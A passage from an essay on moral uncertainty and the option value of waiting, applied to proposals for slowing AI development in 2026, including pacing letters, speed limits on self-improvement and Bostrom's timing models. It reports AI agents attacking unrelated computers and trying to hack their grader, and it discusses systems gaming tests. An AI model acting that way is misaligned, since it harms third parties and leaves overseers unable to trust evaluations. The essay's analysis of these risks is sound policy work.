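His argument doesn't show that a morally uncertain person must reject realism, and he doesn't claim it does. She could be sure of some moral facts and unsure of others. But the argument is a problem for a council that wants to wait because it has no idea what it should do about the valley and is certain that there is a right answer. The more confused the council is, and the less it can say about how anyone would find the answer, the less reason it has for a high p.

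### Facts that nobody could detect

So far p has combined the chance r that there is a moral fact about the valley with the chance d that the town would discover it within ten years if it existed. Since p is r times d, waiting yields 6 + 2rd. A council that is 90% sure of realism, but thinks it has only an even chance of discovering the fact, can expect 6.9 from waiting and should build now.

The wager removes only r from the calculation. If the council ignores every case in which realism is false, it compares 7 with 6 + 2d, so it should wait only if d is more than one half. If nobody could ever detect the fact, d is zero and waiting yields 6, even for a council that is certain of realism. The valley might be worth 10, and flooding it would then be a terrible mistake, but waiting would do nothing to prevent it.

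This possibility is awkward for people who bet on moral facts beyond the natural world. Carlsmith doubts that such facts exist mainly because we would have no suitable way of knowing about them. A realist can reply that we know some of them by reflection, as we seem to know mathematics, and could learn more. She should then be able to say what progress would look like. If towns with very different histories thought about their valleys separately and reached the same view, that would be some evidence that they were detecting a moral fact, though they might also agree because people everywhere have similar feelings about meadows.

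So a council of realists that doesn't know how to find out what the valley is worth should build this year, unless it expects to learn something else. A council of constructivists might do better to wait if its residents haven't yet worked out what they care about.

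## What this means for slowing the AI transition

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over most of the work that people now do with their minds. Like the town council, those who want to slow it often argue for waiting because some mistakes would be permanent and later people will know more. People who build advanced AI too fast might lose control of it, or end up in lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. Whether moral anti-realism weakens the argument for waiting depends on what the people making it expect later people to know.

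### Keeping the future open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk is a threat of extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bostrom reasoned that if we are deeply unsure what our ultimate goals should be, we should preserve and, if possible, improve our ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it.

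The word "recognize" suggests that the value already exists. A constructivist can instead read it as working out what people would value on reflection, in which case the argument holds to the extent that reflection has a fixed result. Either way, the argument works only if later people know more than we do and act on that knowledge.

Two other philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built a plan on this idea. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then take time to think about which future would be best before doing anything drastic and irreversible. He and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. MacAskill suggested in an interview that it might last tens of thousands of years, during which nobody would settle other stars.

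The plan treats choosing a future as a matter of discovery, but MacAskill has since given reasons to doubt that everyone would reach the same conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of his essay series *Better Futures*, he and Fin Moorehouse argue that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after reflection. People with different ultimate aims mostly want the same means, such as health and money, and they may disagree more once those are plentiful. Moorehouse and MacAskill put more hope in people with different aims striking bargains, as long as nobody resorts to threats and power stays spread out.

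An anti-realist has even less reason to expect agreement, but it matters how people would disagree. If people would each reach a fixed but different conclusion, they all have something to discover, and learning how their conclusions differ helps them bargain, as talking helped the arborist and the baker. If each person's conclusion depends on which argument she heard first, there is much less to discover, and a bargain made this year might suit nobody next year.

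### What people asked for in 2026

Nobody who could slow AI has proposed waiting tens of thousands of years. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world doesn't yet have the tools to slow frontier AI progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They also wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the request, stresses that the signatories want preparations and aren't asking anyone to change pace yet.

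The letter applies the option-value argument one step earlier than the town did, to gaining the ability to wait. The council could decide to wait on its own, but an AI company can't, because its competitors would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who think a slowdown may soon be necessary, though no lab can slow down alone without losing ground. Each lab is like the town that could decide to wait and still have a regional authority flood the valley. Tools for coordination would make that outcome less likely, and they could be worth having even for someone who thinks slowing down today would be a mistake.

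Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), the steps he proposes for China range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

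Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about systems that can. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he would use the time for more careful operations, aligning systems with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

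Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 relies on the condition that waiting is useful only if new information can arrive. But he also wants time for public deliberation about how society uses AI, and his objection is weaker there. People could start discussing which decisions they wanted to keep for themselves before a model could hack a computer.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his essay, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

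On 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

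In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland uses a model of AI progress to estimate the median delays these measures would cause. He generously assumes that the waiting periods cover every small improvement.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
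| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of the later pretraining run at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are uncertain because they depend on guesses about how fast AI would improve itself. Still, they suggest that the measures Anthropic has actually taken would gain weeks, while the company's head has said that gaining a year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

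Almost all of these proposals rely on learning facts. Whether a system will attack a computer that nobody asked it to attack doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist, so a moral anti-realist can support this kind of slowdown for the same reasons as a realist. Some of the safety work adds new options, which isn't learning in the narrow sense. Engineers do this when they find a better way to train a model, much as the town did when it found a better site for its dam.

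The puzzle about constructed values also matters to people who want more time for other reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Public support could grow because people learned something, worked out what they wanted, or got used to the idea.

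### Four reasons to slow down

Each kind of learning calls for a different slowdown.

| What the delay is for | What it would have to contain | When it should end | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as whether a system is reliable | Tests on capable systems, safety research, outside evaluators with access | When the evidence is good enough to decide, or further tests couldn't change the decision | Rivals who keep building, or systems that behave well only in tests |
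| Discovery, such as what people would want from AI on reflection | Specific options to compare, good information, and separate groups who hear the arguments in different orders | When more discussion stops changing the groups' views | Views that depend on the order of the arguments or on who runs the discussion |
| Formation, such as attitudes to AI minds that only living with them will form | Small, varied trials that people can reverse | On a date that people fix in advance | Trials that push everyone the same way, or habits that nobody can undo |
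| Nothing to learn, such as how to share work with machines once every study is in | Only the time it takes to hold a fair vote | At once | Any cost of delay |

To be 95% confident that its AI system makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 test tasks without one, because a system that failed at that rate would still pass them all about 5% of the time. The company can run many copies of the system at once, so this might take only days. Designing tasks that resemble real use takes longer, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for agents that work together.

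Agents that tried to hack their own grader raise a harder problem. If a system can work out what a test rewards, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Like the biologist's least accurate reports, such a result may be too unreliable to change anyone's decision. A slowdown meant to gather facts therefore has to be used to improve the tests as well as run them. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme by Alaga and Schuett, ties the length of a pause to test results. A developer whose model fails would stop certain work, other developers would be told and stop related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. That would be better than a fixed 14 days if the thresholds were meaningful. Lifland doubts that they would be yet, because he thinks the present science of risk assessment can't avoid contested judgment calls. He favours limits on the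 computing power that companies spend on AI research.

People can discover whether they would want AI to look after their elderly parents. A woman may say no to a pollster, then learn that a machine could lift her father and keep track of his pills while his nurse sat and talked to him, and realize that she had wanted this all along. She needed a more specific option, as London and Mohseni's theorem describes. A delay of some months could let many people do this kind of thinking in separate panels, like the ones the town could use. If the panels agreed about nurses but not about judges, a government would know to leave the decision about judges open for longer.

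None of this requires companies to stop training models, as long as they put off irreversible steps. Someone could therefore accept the case for public reflection on AI and still think that research should continue at full speed in the meantime. But fast research may bring those steps closer than people expect, so the pace of research can be treated as a separate question only if somebody can tell in advance which steps are irreversible.

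Attitudes to AI minds are a different case. Suppose a government gives every household in some towns an AI companion for ten years, and allows AI only in offices in the others. In the companion towns, 70% of people come to think it would be wrong to delete a companion, compared with 10% in the office towns. A national survey would find 40% against deletion if half of the towns had companions, and a 55% majority if three quarters did. The result would depend on how the government divided up the towns as much as on anything about companions.

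Whether AI systems feel anything is a factual question, and scientists might separately learn something about it. But people's fondness for AI companions is poor evidence, because a company can design a companion to seem lonely whatever it feels. Waiting without AI companions wouldn't be neutral either, because people would get used to living without them. People's developing attitudes give a government little reason to slow everything down, but a better reason to keep its trials varied and to avoid permanent laws that grant rights to AI minds or rule them out.

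Finally, suppose people know what machines can do and what they themselves care about, and still can't decide how much work to keep for themselves. Some find the considerations evenly balanced, while others are sure of their view and sure that their opponents won't change theirs. A vote or compromise could settle the matter, and waiting would improve neither. It is hard to believe that anyone has reached this point about AI in 2026.

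### When to slow down

Some information comes only from building and using AI. Bostrom (2026) takes this into account in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He suggests that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly until AI is about as capable as people, then pause briefly before using it everywhere. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn more from a pause at that stage than from a much earlier one, because they could study the systems that matter.

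A pause planned for the last moment may come too late if nobody can tell whether the next model is the dangerous one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's September essay seemed to him like slowing to 50, and the November one more like 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. How early to slow down depends on how well people can measure what a model can do. Improving those measurements now makes a later pause more useful, so some of the learning has to come before the slowdown it would justify.

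Discovery depends less on timing, because people can reflect on their wishes with today's systems in front of them. But they can reflect only on options they have thought of, and they will probably think of new ones when more capable systems arrive.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom thinks that delaying superintelligence means more people die, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient can die in the meantime.

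He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching, and counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would either kill everyone, with probability x, or keep people's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching gives them a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

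that is, if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below one third.

But people have to choose when to launch, and safety research may reduce x in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% today. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying in any given year, and if she dies before the launch she gets none of the benefit. Waiting a year is worth it to her only if that year's research cuts the risk to about 18% or less. The table shows the best whole number of years to wait if research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year.

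| Share of the remaining risk that each year removes | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 25% | 3 years |
| 90% | 1 year |

These figures are simplified, but Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern. Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In most of his cases the best delay is under ten years. Discounting later benefits usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting a much better life after the transition shortens it.

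This is a strong argument against delaying for decades to learn what people value, if only the interests of people now alive count. Bostrom doesn't claim that only those interests count. In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he leaves out other important factors that bear on which timing is best overall. The paper also cites his earlier finding that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be right when they lower the risk of extinction. A person who cares about future generations may think a century's delay worthwhile if it lowers that risk by one percentage point.

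Living people also care about more than how long they live. Many would give up some years of their own life to make it more likely that their grandchildren get to live. Most have never worked out how many years they would give up, or for how distant a descendant. The best length of a delay therefore depends on a question about values that people could begin to answer during a short delay, though those who die in the meantime would be worse off for the wait.

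The economist Robin Hanson made a different complaint in a 2021 essay whose title calls the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". He pointed out that many small choices constantly add up to changes that people can't practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government, with control over far more than a few dangerous technologies. People would also grow used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required wide agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

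The long reflection might itself cause the kind of lock-in it is meant to prevent. This objection seems right about a reflection that halts most change, and it is a problem for anti-realists in particular. People might still discover a fixed moral truth after a thousand years of holding back, but if they form their values as they live, those years would produce people who like holding back. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a looser alternative, a world that preserves many societies and moral views so that the better ones can win out. This is much better suited to forming values, though it requires some protection against one society taking over the rest.

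Hanson's objection has less force against a delay that covers one technology for a few years, and he allowed that people might slow a few areas for a limited time. But a body that could enforce even this would be powerful. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei models his speed limit on arms control, and that such treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to see inside to check the limit, and the more they could see, the harder it might be to take that power away from them later.

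### Who changes people's minds

During a delay, people keep talking to existing AI systems. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

These results show that a system can change people's opinions, but not that it misleads them, since it can persuade with true and relevant facts. Whoever builds the system has some choice about which way it moves people. A resident who expected ten years of the dam company's advertising had no reason to trust the opinion she would end up with. People who ask a chatbot whether governments should restrict AI companies are in a similar position, because an AI company built the chatbot.

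Slowing frontier development doesn't stop AI from influencing what people want. If companies stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones they have, the public will spend the delay using systems that can already out-argue most people. This matters a great deal if the delay is meant to find out what people want, but hardly at all if it is meant to find out whether a system is reliable, because engineers can check that against test results.

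A period of reflection on AI would need protecting from AI influence in a way that a safety pause wouldn't. The panels could do without AI advisers, but those advisers might explain the options better than anyone else could. The panels could instead use several advisers from rivals with opposing interests and check whether the choice of adviser changes the outcome, though this wouldn't reveal a bias that all the advisers shared.

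### Whether later people will use the option

Even a delay that teaches people a lot is wasted if they ignore what they learn. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this objection to the argument that we should prevent extinction so that later generations can decide what to do. It focuses on moral views that give priority to preventing suffering. If careful and well-meaning people end up in control, they may well use the option to decide later wisely, but that isn't the future people worry about. In the futures that go badly, the people in control don't reflect at all, so the option does nothing to prevent the suffering.

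The objection also applies to delaying AI, but those who design a three-year slowdown know roughly who will govern when it ends, whereas someone who prevents extinction can do little about who governs a thousand years later. In the valley example, waiting for a perfect report is worthwhile only if the later council is more likely than not to act on it. The answers Washington and Beijing gave in September suggest that the chance of this may be low for AI, but governments can change their minds within a few years, and a serious accident might make them do so sooner.

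The people who run a slowdown can improve those odds. A government that promises in advance to hold back any system that fails a certain test is more likely to do so than one that promises to think about the results. Such promises work for questions of fact, because people can describe in advance the result that should change their decision. They are less useful when people are still discovering what they want, because nobody can say now what they will conclude, although a government can at least promise to put a panel's conclusions to a vote. If the values have yet to form, a promise might do harm by tying later people to a test they no longer care about.

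### Short delays and endless ones

Those who want to slow AI disagree most about how the slowdown should end. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. He cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, since that would remove only the danger from authoritarian states. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an indefinite global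 ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Hardly anyone in this debate openly argues for a permanent delay, but a delay can become permanent without anyone choosing that if it is meant to last until people know something that can't be known. Research could show that a particular system won't attack other computers, but it may never show what humanity really values if reflection has no fixed result. A society that waited for that second answer would in effect have chosen a future without advanced AI, and would never have compared it with the alternatives.

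The safest default depends on what the delay is for. If companies are waiting for evidence that a system won't kill people, the restriction should stay in place until the evidence arrives, because a mistake can't be undone and the question has an answer. If people are waiting to see what they will come to care about, the restriction should lapse on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. That would also answer Hanson's worry that a small group could keep the delay going. A slowdown with both purposes could have separate rules for each, so that once a system has passed its safety tests, the debate about values can't delay it for longer than everyone agreed at the start.
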